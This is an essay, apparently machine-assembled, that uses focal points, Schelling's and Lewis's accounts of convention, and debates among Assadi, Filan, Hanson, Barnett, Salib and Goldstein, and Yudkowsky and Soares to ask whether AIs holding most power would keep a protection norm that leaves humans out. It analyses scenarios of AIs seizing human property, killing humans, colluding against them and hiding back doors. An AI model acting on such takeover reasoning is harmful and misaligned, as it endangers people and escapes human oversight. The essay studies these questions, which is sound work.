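# Focal points, precedent and whether protection can be limited to AIs without unravelling

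## Focal points, conventions and the question about AI

Rules against killing and robbing usually protect only some parties. Human law, for example, forbids killing people but allows killing cattle for food. If AI systems come to hold most of the world's power, they may keep similar rules among themselves, and those rules may or may not protect humans. Whether a rule that excluded humans would last depends largely on what the AIs would expect of one another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers the basic tools for working this out.

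Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, control most of the world's computing power, factories and weapons. A is the strongest, and no other party can currently resist it. C is the weakest of the three, and humans are weaker still, but they own land, power stations and data centres that any of the AIs could use. Everyone expects a more capable AI, D, to exist within a few years, whether A or someone else builds it. So far the AIs have not killed, robbed or disabled one another. A is now considering taking what the humans own.

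The humans cannot stop A, so any reason A has to hold back must come from the other AIs. C may conclude that the next weakest party will lose protection next. By the time D arrives, A will no longer be the strongest party, and there will be a precedent for the strongest party deciding whom the rules protect. On one view, this makes the exclusion of humans unstable. On the opposing view, "protect agents of my kind" is as durable as any other rule, since human societies have left animals out of their laws for millennia without those laws breaking down.

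A *protection norm* is a shared rule against killing, robbing or disabling those it covers, and its *scope* is the set of agents it covers. A *dominant AI* is an AI, or a tightly united group of AIs, that nobody else can currently resist, such as A in the example. A *successor* is a later and more capable AI, such as D.

### A game that payoffs do not settle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) introduces the coordination game with two friends who want to have dinner together but cannot reach each other by phone. There are two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, and neither friend cares which they choose as long as they both go to the same one. In each cell below, the first number is what the first friend gets and the second is what the second friend gets.

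| | Second friend: Luigi's | Second friend: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **First friend: Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First friend: Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing his or her own choice alone. If both friends are at Luigi's, whoever leaves for Fabio's drops from 1 to 0, so that cell is an equilibrium. The same goes for both at Fabio's. In the other two cells either friend would gain by switching, so neither cell is an equilibrium. (There is also an equilibrium in which each friend tosses a coin, but then they miss each other half the time.)

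So there are two good outcomes, and the payoffs don't favour either. If the restaurants' names were swapped, the numbers would stay the same, so any argument from the payoffs for Luigi's is an equally good argument for Fabio's. More intelligence would not help the friends choose between them. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out a theory of how perfectly rational players should choose among equilibria, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, its solution for this game is for both friends to randomise.

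An expectation about where the other will go would settle the matter. A friend who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to go to Luigi's should go there too. How strong the expectation has to be depends on the stakes, which the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) illustrates with a harsher set of payoffs. Suppose a player gets 3 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, 0 for choosing the second while the other chooses the first, and −26 for choosing the first while the other chooses the second. If the other player chooses the first option with probability *p*, choosing it too has an expected payoff of 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*), and choosing the second has an expected payoff of 1 − *p*. The first option is better only if *p* is above 0.9. Both players would be better off if they both chose the first option, but a player who is only 80% sure that the other will choose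 it should still choose the second. An AI that disarms in reliance on a protection norm is in a similar position, because being wrong once may be fatal.

### Schelling's meeting problem

Where might such expectations come from? In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described asking people in New Haven, Connecticut, where they would go to meet somebody in New York City. They had no prior understanding about where to meet and could not communicate, and the other person had the same instructions. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when asked for a time as well, nearly all of them said noon. Schelling admitted that his sample was unscientific.

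His other puzzles had similar results. When people had to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. In another puzzle, 24 out of 41 people ticked the upper left square of sixteen identical ones. Two-fifths of those asked to write any positive number wrote 1.

Schelling called the options on which people converge focal points. A *focal point* is an option that people who must match choices without talking expect one another to pick because it stands out, and *salience* is the property of standing out, for reasons that need not have anything to do with payoffs. The reasoning runs in a loop: each person goes where the other will go, and the other is going wherever he or she expects the first to go. Prominence helps to close the loop. So does uniqueness, and it may matter more. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house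 all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads went to four different ones. (Current language models can play these games too. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than twenty and found that they often match human success rates but miss cultural cues.)

Friends trying to meet have no conflict of interest, but Schelling's larger claim was that salience also settles cases in which interests partly conflict. In one variant, if both players say heads, player A gets $3 and player B gets $2. If both say tails, the prizes are reversed, and if they differ, neither gets anything. Heads was again the most common choice, picked by 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's. Most B's chose heads, even though it offered them the smaller prize, because they expected the A's to expect it of them.

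However, a little conflict took away much of the advantage over tossing coins. Paired at random, those players would match about 58% of the time, compared with 75% in the version without a conflict and 50% for people tossing coins. The B's would average roughly $1.25 each, the same as if they had tossed coins.

Stronger cues survived better. Three players, each holding one of the letters A, B and C, had to write all three letters in the same order. If they succeeded, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Most wrote A, B, C, including 14 of the 16 people who held C and would get the least from that order. Three players choosing at these rates would all match about 55% of the time, compared with once in 36 for random lists. Schelling also asked people to act as commanders of two opposing forces and draw a line on a map, with a clash to follow if the two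 sides' lines differed. Fourteen people on each side drew the line along the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines.

He thought focal points also influenced people who could talk to each other. A negotiator who has demanded 60% and falls back to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who falls back to 49% looks like someone who will keep conceding, since whatever argument moved him from 50% to 49% will also move him to 48%. Similarly, retreating troops can make a stand at a river. A focal point can therefore be a place to stop as well as a place to meet, and its use as a stopping place is what matters for exclusion.

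The focal outcome need not be fair. Schelling concluded that a solution that discriminates against one party may be the only one on which expectations can converge. The player with the letter C could ruin the game for everyone by writing something else, and accepted $1 because the alternative was nothing. Humans in the opening case have no such veto, so Schelling's conclusion doesn't justify leaving them out, even if "AIs only" is the rule that stands out. A, B and C need to match one another, but whether they also need to match the humans is in dispute.

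### Why "no gas" held

The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War had poison gas but did not use it against each other. Schelling describes this as a largely tacit agreement and asks what other agreement they could have reached without talking. The alternatives included allowing gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made more sense or treated the two sides more evenly. But with a rule of "some gas", each side would have had to guess how much the other thought was allowed, where and under what circumstances, and a rule of "no gas" avoided that guesswork.

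He argues the same way about nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s engineers could make a nuclear weapon smaller than the largest conventional bomb, so the size of the explosion no longer separated nuclear weapons from conventional ones. He imagines a group of people who win a prize if, writing separately, they all propose the same limit on nuclear weapons. The limit can involve size, targets, warning, who uses them first or anything else. He predicts that people who write "none at all" will match others, while those who write some intermediate rule will match few or none. Limits in war have to differ in kind from their alternatives, because a limit that differs only in degree gives neither side a reason to think the other will stop there.

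On this account, such a limit has authority because people expect it to hold. The parallel, the river or the word "nuclear" only gives those expectations something to attach to. During the Korean War, Chinese bombers based in Manchuria touched down briefly on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. This made no physical difference, but the raids then counted as coming from North Korea, and the United States left the bases in China alone.

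Breaking a limit can do damage in two ways. The parties may not find another stopping place in time, and the breach shows that the authority of the remaining rules, as Schelling puts it, "cannot be taken for granted". He expected the first use of a nuclear weapon in a limited war to create "a contrary precedent" and to discredit that limit for good. The argument that leaving humans out would endanger AIs is almost the same, with the exclusion of a weaker party in place of the use of a nuclear weapon.

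Schelling was less sure by the time of his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). He asks there whether the tradition of not using nuclear weapons could have recovered if President Truman had broken it in Korea, and answers that nobody knows. Renewed horror might have strengthened the taboo, or the weapons might have proved useful and other governments might have followed.

The history in the lecture also shows that a limit can survive repeated challenges from officials. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the National Security Council that "we should break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. Later that year President Eisenhower approved a policy document that described nuclear weapons as being as available as any other munitions. In 1955 he said in public that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets as one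 would use a bullet. The taboo survived these statements, even though they came from the most powerful government in the world, and by 1964 President Johnson was counting the nineteen years of non-use as a reason for continuing. Since nobody used the weapons in those years, the history doesn't show whether the limit would have survived their use, which matters more.

The Soviet war in Afghanistan comes closer to the position of humans among AIs. The Soviet Union fought for years against an enemy with no nuclear weapons and accepted a humiliating defeat, and Schelling doubts that using the bomb there would even have occurred to anyone. So a limit can restrain a strong party's conduct toward a weak one that cannot reply in kind. But this limit covered only a type of weapon, and the Soviet army killed Afghans in great numbers by other means. A protection norm has to settle *whom* one may not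 kill, which the nuclear taboo did not do.

### Lewis on convention and precedent

Schelling explained how people solve a problem they have never met before. Lewis asked how they keep solving it once it recurs, and his answer, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as still arguably the received view in philosophy, was convention. In the version set out by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if five things hold and are common knowledge among them:

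1. Everyone follows it.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each person wants everyone to follow it, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is some incompatible regularity that each person would want everyone to follow instead, if at least all but one followed that.

Driving on the right is the standard example, and it meets the fifth condition because everyone could drive on the left instead. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. The essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* illustrates why common knowledge matters with the example of two people who must find each other in Paris. If one of them has lost a phone, the other may be waiting for a reply instead of guessing where to meet. If the whole city's network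 is down, each knows that the other is also guessing, and the Eiffel Tower at noon becomes a much better guess.

A protection norm fits this definition badly. The fourth condition requires each party to want both to conform and for the others to conform, but a strong AI might want everyone else to refrain from robbery while it robs. Lewis restricted his account to situations in which interests mostly coincide. Later writers, including the economist Robert Sugden, dropped this restriction, partly because property customs seem to be conventions even though each owner would be happy for others to give way. The wider sense is the useful one for AIs. In this sense, a *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it.

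Lewis treats precedent as a special case of salience. If two people met at a certain place yesterday and need to meet again today, that place stands out because they met there, even if they first did so by luck. A story about an earlier meeting can have the same effect if both have heard it. Each success gives them more reason to expect the next, so the pattern can sustain itself indefinitely. A boundary that protects only AIs could likewise last, however arbitrary its origin, as long as every AI kept expecting the others to respect it. But a single conspicuous act against humans could also become the precedent that everyone remembers when a similar case comes up.

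But a new case can resemble a precedent in more than one respect. Suppose a telephone call is cut off, and the person who placed it calls back. The next day the other person places the call, and it is cut off again. They could follow the rule "the original caller calls back" or the rule "the same person as yesterday calls back", but the two rules now pick out different people. Lewis observes that any precedent resembles a new case in innumerable ways, and that precedents guide people only because they happen to notice the same few. Courts face the same difficulty when they decide which earlier rulings apply. If A strips the humans of their property, C can describe this as "AIs took from non-AIs" or as "the strongest took from the weakest", and C is safe only under the first description.

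Some philosophers doubt that salience can do this much. Margaret Gilbert objects that an option's standing out gives nobody a reason to choose it unless there is also a reason to think that others will. Sugden replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that learning from experience does not avoid the problem, because people who extend a past pattern must already agree on which pattern they saw. Even a long record of observed behaviour, then, would not settle for A, C and D which pattern they had seen.

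### The two rules

The *AI-only rule* is a norm that protects AIs but not humans. The *all-agents rule* is a norm that protects every agent able to take part in agreements, including humans. Choosing between them means choosing where to draw a boundary, since the all-agents rule also leaves some beings out, such as cattle.

The choice between rules resembles the friends' choice between restaurants. If A and B enforce the same rule, whether all-agents or AI-only, each knows what the other will punish. If A enforces the all-agents rule and B the AI-only rule, B may seize a power station that it considers unprotected, and A will treat the seizure as a crime. Both do better when their rules match, so either rule could be an equilibrium. The AI-only rule may also benefit the AIs more, because they get to keep what the humans had, much as heads paid one of Schelling's players an extra dollar. Unlike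 the two friends, however, these players change over time. C may fall further behind, and D, which doesn't exist yet, need not accept a boundary that others drew before it arrived.

*Unravelling* is a sequence in which one exclusion makes the next more likely, until the rule protects few or none. In the example, the AIs drop humans, then C, then B, and finally D drops A. The AI-only rule unravels only if excluding humans puts C in more danger than keeping them in would have. If A would have attacked C anyway, as soon as it benefited from doing so, then excluding humans did not contribute to C's fall, and the all-agents rule would not have saved C either.

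## The case that excluding humans invites further exclusions

Guive Assadi argues that AIs would endanger their own property if they took everything humans own, even when humans no longer did useful work. He makes this argument in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last revised in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI laboratories simulated tasks for training their models. Daniel Filan questioned him at length about the argument in February 2026, in episode 48 of Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP.

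Assadi proposes that humans let AIs own property, so that AIs have something to lose if the system breaks down. They could earn wages, hold land, shares and bonds, and make contracts. He means later AIs whose goals stay fairly constant across situations, not the models of early 2026. By then, he supposes, humans may live entirely off rents and dividends, so they can't rely on their usefulness to protect them.

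In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Property is secure mainly because everybody expects everybody else to respect it. Few owners could defend what they have against all the others combined.
2. If AIs took everything that humans own, each AI would have less reason to expect the others to respect property in general.
3. Many AIs would have cause to think they might be next, because some AIs will be weaker than others and newer ones will overtake them all.
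4. Frightened AIs would work and invest less, or charge more, and this would hurt even the strongest AIs, which buy from them and employ them.
5. The strongest AIs would lose more in this way than they gained from the humans.

If all five hold, robbing humans is a mistake even for an AI that doesn't care about them. Killing humans is the most thorough way to rob them, so Assadi applies the same reasoning to genocide.

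His illustration of the first premise is Alaska. Everything there that the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards. (The prize is also smaller than it sounds, at around $3,000 for each of the other Americans.)

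Assadi says he doesn't count the Alaska thought experiment as evidence. Filan also doubts that it carries over to AIs. He is in much the same position as an Alaskan, so he can easily imagine being next. Alaskans work and would fight back. AIs might see no resemblance between themselves and humans who are idle and much less intelligent.

Assadi thinks the anthropological evidence counts against the idea that respect for property is just a human instinct, which AIs needn't share. Among hunter-gatherers, a skilled hunter who refused to share his kills faced ridicule, then ostracism, and sometimes murder. Modern property rights can't be an instinct if people lived for most of their history without them. If people respect property because large economies need it to function, an economy of AIs may need it too. This is a good reason to expect AIs to have *some* rule about property, but it doesn't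 show that the rule must cover humans.

### Drawing the line at usefulness

In the interview, Assadi uses three types of AI to explain why an AI would care what happened to humans. His A-types are the weakest, the B-types are in the middle and the C-types are the most capable, which reverses the lettering in the opening example. Each type does some of the world's work. Humans are weaker than the A-types and do none of it.

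If the other AIs take the humans' property, the A-types become the weakest group left, and Assadi expects them to conclude that they could be next. Filan replies that they needn't, because the obvious place to draw the line is between groups that produce something, as the A-types do, and groups that don't, like the humans. The stronger AIs would have a good reason to stop there, because attacking the A-types would mean losing their work.

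Assadi answers that the A-types won't stay useful. One day newer AIs will do everything better than the A-types, who will then have savings and no job, just as the humans did. If the rule by then is that the useful may take from the useless, it will apply to the A-types, who will have helped to establish it. He compares this to the maxim that whoever does not work shall not eat, which would harm today's workers once they retire. The B-types can reason the same way about becoming useless, and so can the C-types if something better is coming.

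The reply assumes that AI progress continues after humans have fallen behind, and that older AIs can't keep up with it. Perhaps they could keep up through upgrades, but Assadi responds that humans might then be upgraded too, for instance by running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. Filan thinks AIs would have the advantage, because their builders can design them to be easy to improve, whereas the brain didn't evolve to be. If he's right, AIs could limit protection to those who are still useful and permanently qualify for it themselves. Assadi also wonders whether AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but he has no idea whether they would and doesn't rest the argument on it.

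Even if the A-types do become obsolete, Assadi's answer gives them a reason to oppose only one kind of rule, one that protects those who are useful. The AI-only rule would protect AIs whether they worked or not, so an A-type could support it, help to rob the humans, and still expect to keep its savings. To show that this would be a mistake, he needs to explain why the A-type should distrust the AI-only rule once the humans are gone.

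### Robbing the old

The comparison with retirement goes back at least to the economist Robin Hanson, whose blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) Assadi recommends to his readers. Hanson argued that most people choosing a country to retire to would look first for low prices, people they liked and little risk of robbery, rather than survey the inhabitants' values. Humans among vastly more capable robots would be like retirees abroad, with few skills to sell, so they should care mostly about whether the robots respected their property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves. He said little about why the robots would choose to do this.

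*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Someone who wants to rob a minority must win over a majority, measured by power, and anyone approached too early may report the plot. If the plot succeeds anyway, the winners belong to a smaller group with a record of looting its minorities, and the next plot is easier to organise because everyone has more reason to expect others to join. Those who foresee this will hesitate to join the first plot. Some AIs may be sure they will always end up on the winning side, but the plot still fails if they can't form a majority without the AIs that are less sure.

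The same essay concedes that a clear enough boundary could change this. If an obvious line separates the victims from everybody else, and no other line is as clear, the looting may look like a special case, "a good stopping point on a slippery slope". It therefore advises keeping such a line from forming. Humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures, all living under one legal system.

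Hanson came back to retirees in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains that think much faster than the originals. He argued that people today refrain from killing retirees and taking their savings partly because they have social ties to them, and partly because killing and robbing them would threaten the legal and financial institutions on which everyone relies. He noted that the comparison is flawed because today's workers expect to retire, while no em expects to become a human. He answered that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

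Matthew Barnett stated the argument in more general terms in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and defended it in the comments. He argued that AIs will "get old", in the sense that newer AIs will make them obsolete. An AI that expects this won't want a norm of robbing old and vulnerable agents, because it will later become one.

A commenter called Marcel D objected that Barnett's argument overlooks the collective action problem. If one AI can get away with theft, and its theft barely affects what the others do, it may as well steal before they do. Barnett replied that he was relying on laws against theft, rather than norms, to stop a lone thief. Taking all the wealth of everyone over 90, say, would require a collective decision, and the people making it would know they were setting a norm for their own old age.

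This answers Marcel D in cases where many parties have to agree. But it's hard to tell how much of people's restraint toward those over 90 comes from such foresight. Most people would refuse to rob them even with a guarantee of never growing old. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* similarly argues that the safety of the elderly and the left-handed is poor evidence for the power of law, because it could also be explained by compassion, which AIs may lack.

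Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, expected the cycle of generations to end once some generation of AIs could build successors that reliably shared its goals. That generation would no longer have to fear its successors, so only the generations before it would be at risk. Barnett thinks perfect solutions of this kind are more fiction than reality, and that small defects will remain at every level of AI.

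In the opening example, moreover, the strongest AI can rob the humans without anybody's agreement, so the other AIs' worries about old age matter only if those AIs can punish it afterwards.

### Strikes, copies and sabotage

Filan asks Assadi to imagine an economy in which the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do none. In this economy, the best AIs will never become obsolete, so they have no reason to fear for themselves. Filan asks what would then stop them from robbing the humans.

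Assadi answers that the weaker AIs might respond with something like a general strike, though they wouldn't have to stop work altogether. Workers who doubt that they'll keep their earnings want higher pay, and the best AIs, as their employers, would bear the cost. He points to the collapse of Russian output after the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops, although that seizure hit nearly every kind of owner, not one clearly separate group.

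An example with invented numbers shows how large the cost must be to deter the robbery. Suppose the humans own property worth 50, the weaker AIs earn 40 a year between them, and after the robbery they demand 10% more to cover the risk of being next. The best AIs gain 50 once and lose 4 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, losing 4 a year for ever equals losing 80 now, so the robbery doesn't pay. If the weaker AIs stop demanding the extra 10% within twenty years, it does pay, but barely. It also pays if the humans own 100, however long the fear lasts.

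The argument therefore depends on the other AIs staying worried for a long time, and it's weakest while humans still own a large share of the world. Assadi expects that share to shrink, since AIs will earn more than humans and invest what they earn. Eventually humans would own little worth fighting over. But AIs might become able to rob humans well before then, while humans still own a lot.

The prize may also be larger than any market price suggests. Barnett argued that even an AI that wanted nothing except paperclips could take a job and buy them. A commenter, harfe, replied that such an AI might expect 10^18 paperclips from honest work and 10^22 from taking over the world. A takeover with a 10% chance of success would then be worth a thousand times as much to it as honest work. Barnett saw no reason to expect the real figures to look like that, and pointed out that the United States does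 better by trading with small countries than it would by occupying them. Premise 5 depends on who is right, and neither offers a way to estimate the figures.

Filan also objects that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and use their computers to run more copies of themselves. Human conquerors can't do this. Assadi agrees that if the rest of the United States invaded Alaska, it couldn't populate the place with an "Alaskan Guive and Alaskan Daniel". An AI that can copy itself has more to gain from attacking its workforce and less to fear from a strike.

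The first of Assadi's two replies is that the weaker AIs could destroy what they hold. A data centre is easier to ruin than land, and if the AIs inside it knew that an attack was coming, they might blow it up, leaving nothing to steal. Filan suspects that owners will protect computers better as the machines become more valuable. Assadi answers that people have put less effort into securing the average computer over time, because computers have become cheap to replace. Both regard the question as open. The average computer is a poor guide, though, because the computers at issue would be the ones that house the AIs.

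The second reply is that small AIs may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work. If so, killing the current ones gains little, because the best AIs would have to replace them. This explains why weaker AIs would continue to exist, but not why the new ones would own anything or have the lasting goals that would make them care about keeping it. Workers without property or lasting goals have no reason to strike over the treatment of humans. So the threat of a strike protects humans only while the best AIs depend on workers that own property and can refuse to work.

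### How one lapse could spread

If robbing humans would do lasting damage to trust in property, a single AI that robs them can damage that trust for all the others. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing something, even though doing so would be irrational. With enough AIs, one of them may do it, and the rest then have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one seizure is 39% with 100 AIs and over 50% with 139. Assadi agrees that such a chain reaction could happen and calls it "somewhat concerning".

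In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan criticized Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Ems (emulated human brains) live through millennia in a single human year, so even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of robbing humanity, Caplan calculated that the chance per human year would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which would last a year or two.

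Assadi proposes that AIs police one another, since a seizure by any one of them undermines a system they all use. If they did, the calculations above would overstate the risk, because most attempts would fail and a failed attempt might even strengthen the rule. Having many AIs would then add safety as well as risk. But Filan observes that a government can restrain its citizens far more easily than its own president, and the same difficulty arises with a dominant AI. The other AIs can punish a weak thief, but their only recourse against one they can't resist is again to withhold their work.

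The chain reaction also complicates the argument's use as a deterrent. A more fragile system gives a far-sighted AI more to lose by robbing humans, but it is also easier for a careless AI to bring down.

### Protection through trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, also want AIs to have property rights, but for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, they model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Under present law, companies own their AIs and have reason to shut down or reprogram any whose goals differ from theirs, and the AIs have reason to resist. The underlying intuition, Salib said in AXRP's episode 44 (2025), is that how AIs treat humans will depend to a significant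 extent on how humans treat them.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them. A contract not to attack wouldn't be enough, because a victim who has been destroyed can't sue. With ordinary contracts, humans could supply computing power, for example, in return for the cure to a disease. Each exchange leaves both sides better off. Destroying the other side means giving up all future exchanges, which in the long run are worth more than a victory.

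Such trade could continue even if AIs were better than humans at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 100 designs or 10 repairs, and a human can produce one of either. The AI gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the human gives up only one. If the AI gives the human five designs for a repair, both come out ahead. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think. But the land and energy that keep a human alive could also run more AIs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that a powerful AI dealing with one human gains more from theft than from trade once the human's replacement uses those resources well enough to make up for whatever the AI loses by stealing them.

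Assadi assumes that humans have no work to sell, and argues that AIs would spare them because of what other AIs would conclude from their removal. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AIs wanting to trade with humans for their work. If there were only one AI, it might still want to trade, but Assadi's argument would fail because no other AI would be watching how it treated humans. If human work became worthless, Salib and Goldstein's reason for peace would disappear, but Assadi's would remain as long as there were many AIs with property to protect.

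Assadi also notes that Salib and Goldstein take the goals of AIs as given, whereas he expects property rights to improve those goals. A company that has to pay its AIs wages can recover the cost of training them only if they choose to give some of the money back, so it would have a commercial reason to build AIs that want to do so.

### Three rival focal points

Property rights for everybody are only one rule on which AIs could converge. Assadi says that his argument works only if moving to another focal point would cost AIs more than it gained them, and he lists three alternatives:

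- property rights for a single superintelligent AI and nobody else
- property rights only for agents with superhuman ability to coordinate
- property rights only for AIs, simply because they are AIs

He concedes that property rights would give humans little protection in the first case, where one AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the world and needs nobody's cooperation. He thinks this case is unlikely, but it's a large part of why he puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% even if people follow his advice. If they don't, he thinks the risk may be twice as high.

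The second alternative would tempt AIs that could act together as if they were one agent. They wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, so they could rob humans without becoming suspicious of each other. Assadi doubts that AIs will ever coordinate that well. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a bargain when each has private information, or when they can't bind their future selves to keep it. Inspecting each other's code may not help much, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one of the builders might hide a back door in it.

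AIs might coordinate imperfectly but still much better than humans. Assadi responds by comparing Amazon to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't rob him, because both belong to the same system of property. The comparison shows that a gap in sophistication doesn't by itself lead to robbery. But Amazon is also subject to courts and police stronger than it is, and the most capable AIs might not be.

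Assadi objects to the AI-only rule on the grounds that most ways of dividing the world, including most natural ones, never lead to war. He asks why the sides would be AIs and humans, when they could equally be mixed coalitions or rival groups of AIs. The AIs of early 2026 don't seem to him to have an alien culture. He thinks the line between AIs and humans would become dangerous mainly if humans gave AIs no rights, because all AIs would then share a grievance, so his remedy includes granting them rights.

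These reasons suggest that AIs might never unite against humans, but they have less force if AIs have already done so. After taking humans' property, the AIs could still agree not to take one another's, and the weakest of them would want that agreement to hold at least as much as the others.

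## The case that a rule protecting only AIs can last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AIs could easily make an agreement of this kind. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they reply to people who expect AIs to respect human property in order to protect their own.

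Yudkowsky and Soares's central example is a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him concludes that he's a thief, because the rule against stealing never covered hens. An AI that took a farm from a human could likewise keep its good reputation among other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares also picture two AIs agreeing on what belongs to each and promising not to touch the other's things without a deal. The agreement would work just as well if it left humans out, and both AIs would have more to divide.

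The example shows that a rule can protect only one group without making anyone in that group feel less safe. But farmers don't expect to end up in the hens' position, whereas Assadi's argument relies on AIs expecting to become obsolete. The example counters his argument only if AIs think of humans as a different kind of thing, rather than as the first of many parties to fall behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power, and say that one can predict this without knowing when or how it would happen.

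In the mouse city, however, humans own little, so they would lose little by cancelling the deeds. Assadi expects AIs to work alongside humans and acquire property under human law for a long time before human work becomes worthless. An AI's claim to its data centre would then rest on the same law as a human's claim to a farm. But even if humans owned houses in the mouse city, they could remove the mice from the land register and leave the other entries unchanged.

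### Why humans don't bargain with animals

Assadi thinks humans leave animals out for a reason that wouldn't apply between AIs and humans. Following the researcher Katja Grace, he argues that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if anybody could explain the job and the pay to them. Mosquitoes might accept artificial blood in return for leaving people alone. Humans don't offer these deals because ants and mosquitoes can't understand an offer, but AIs could bargain with humans, who would understand the terms.

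Filan wasn't convinced when he interviewed Assadi on AXRP. He suggested that advanced AIs might rely on arrangements as far beyond humans as joint-stock companies are beyond ants, and might find it tedious to explain even simple jobs to people. Assadi answered that humans could take part in the economy at whatever level they understood, as an ice cream seller does alongside Amazon.

Filan then pointed out that animals seem to grasp one simple idea, "don't kill me", and humans kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't keep to the rule themselves, since pigs and cattle sometimes kill people and chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs. But his argument doesn't depend on the victims keeping the rule. He expects AIs to spare humans because they fear stronger AIs. By the same reasoning, humans should spare pigs out of fear of AIs, and as Filan observed, they don't.

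Assadi's better answer is that most people have never thought about AIs overtaking them, whereas every AI will know that more capable AIs are coming. People who work on AI risk have thought about this most, so they provide a small test. Filan has the impression that vegetarianism is more common among them than in the general population, but that most of them still eat meat. The evidence is weak, because one person's diet will hardly affect how AIs behave, but it suggests that foresight alone may not do much to protect the weakest.

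### Inspecting one another's minds

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would have to judge each other by how they treated humans. An AI might be able to inspect another's mind and check whether it was going to steal. If existing AIs were too hard to read, they could redesign themselves to make this easier. They could also jointly supervise the building of another AI that they all trusted to act for them.

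An invented example shows why this would matter. Suppose C thinks there's a 50% chance that A respects everyone's property, a 40% chance that A would rob only humans, and a 10% chance that A would rob anybody weaker than itself. If A then robs the humans, C can rule out the first possibility, and the chance that A would rob anybody weaker doubles to 20%. Now suppose C can also inspect A's mind, using a test that catches nine out of ten agents that would rob anybody weaker and never gives a false alarm. If A passes, that chance falls to about 2%, lower than before the robbery, so C has much less to fear from the precedent.

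According to Yudkowsky and Soares, humans couldn't join in because they would be unlikely to come up with a trustworthy design for a joint agent, or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. There may be a natural group of minds that can recognize dishonest proposals, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that humans belong to it.

This reasoning draws the line between minds that can check a design and minds that can't, which is not the same as the line between AIs and humans. Assadi notes that less sophisticated parties might lack the skill to inspect a jointly built agent. If A is far more capable than C, C may be no better than a human at finding a back door in A's proposal. C would therefore have reason to worry about protection based on inspection, even if it were labelled "AIs only".

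Assadi, who thinks neural networks are hard to read even for AIs, adds that human brains can be scanned too. Inspection also only covers minds that already exist, so C might learn what A intends today, but not what A will want after its next upgrade or what D will be like.

In the interview, Filan suggested that AIs might use tools for cooperating that humans haven't thought of. Language and trade let humans cooperate in ways that animals can't, and it would be a strange coincidence if no further advances of this kind were possible. His clearest example was simulation. Assadi agreed that it would be useful. Before starting a business with someone, he would like to run a copy of that person through a thousand situations to see whether they would defraud him. Assadi thinks humans could take part too, if computers could emulate their brains. If only some AIs gained such tools, the others would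 have reason to worry about what had happened to the humans.

### Ending human ownership by law

AIs might also be able to end human ownership without breaking any rule. If they did all the work and held most of the votes, or had enough influence over the officials who set taxes, they could tax land so heavily that people living off their savings couldn't afford to keep it.
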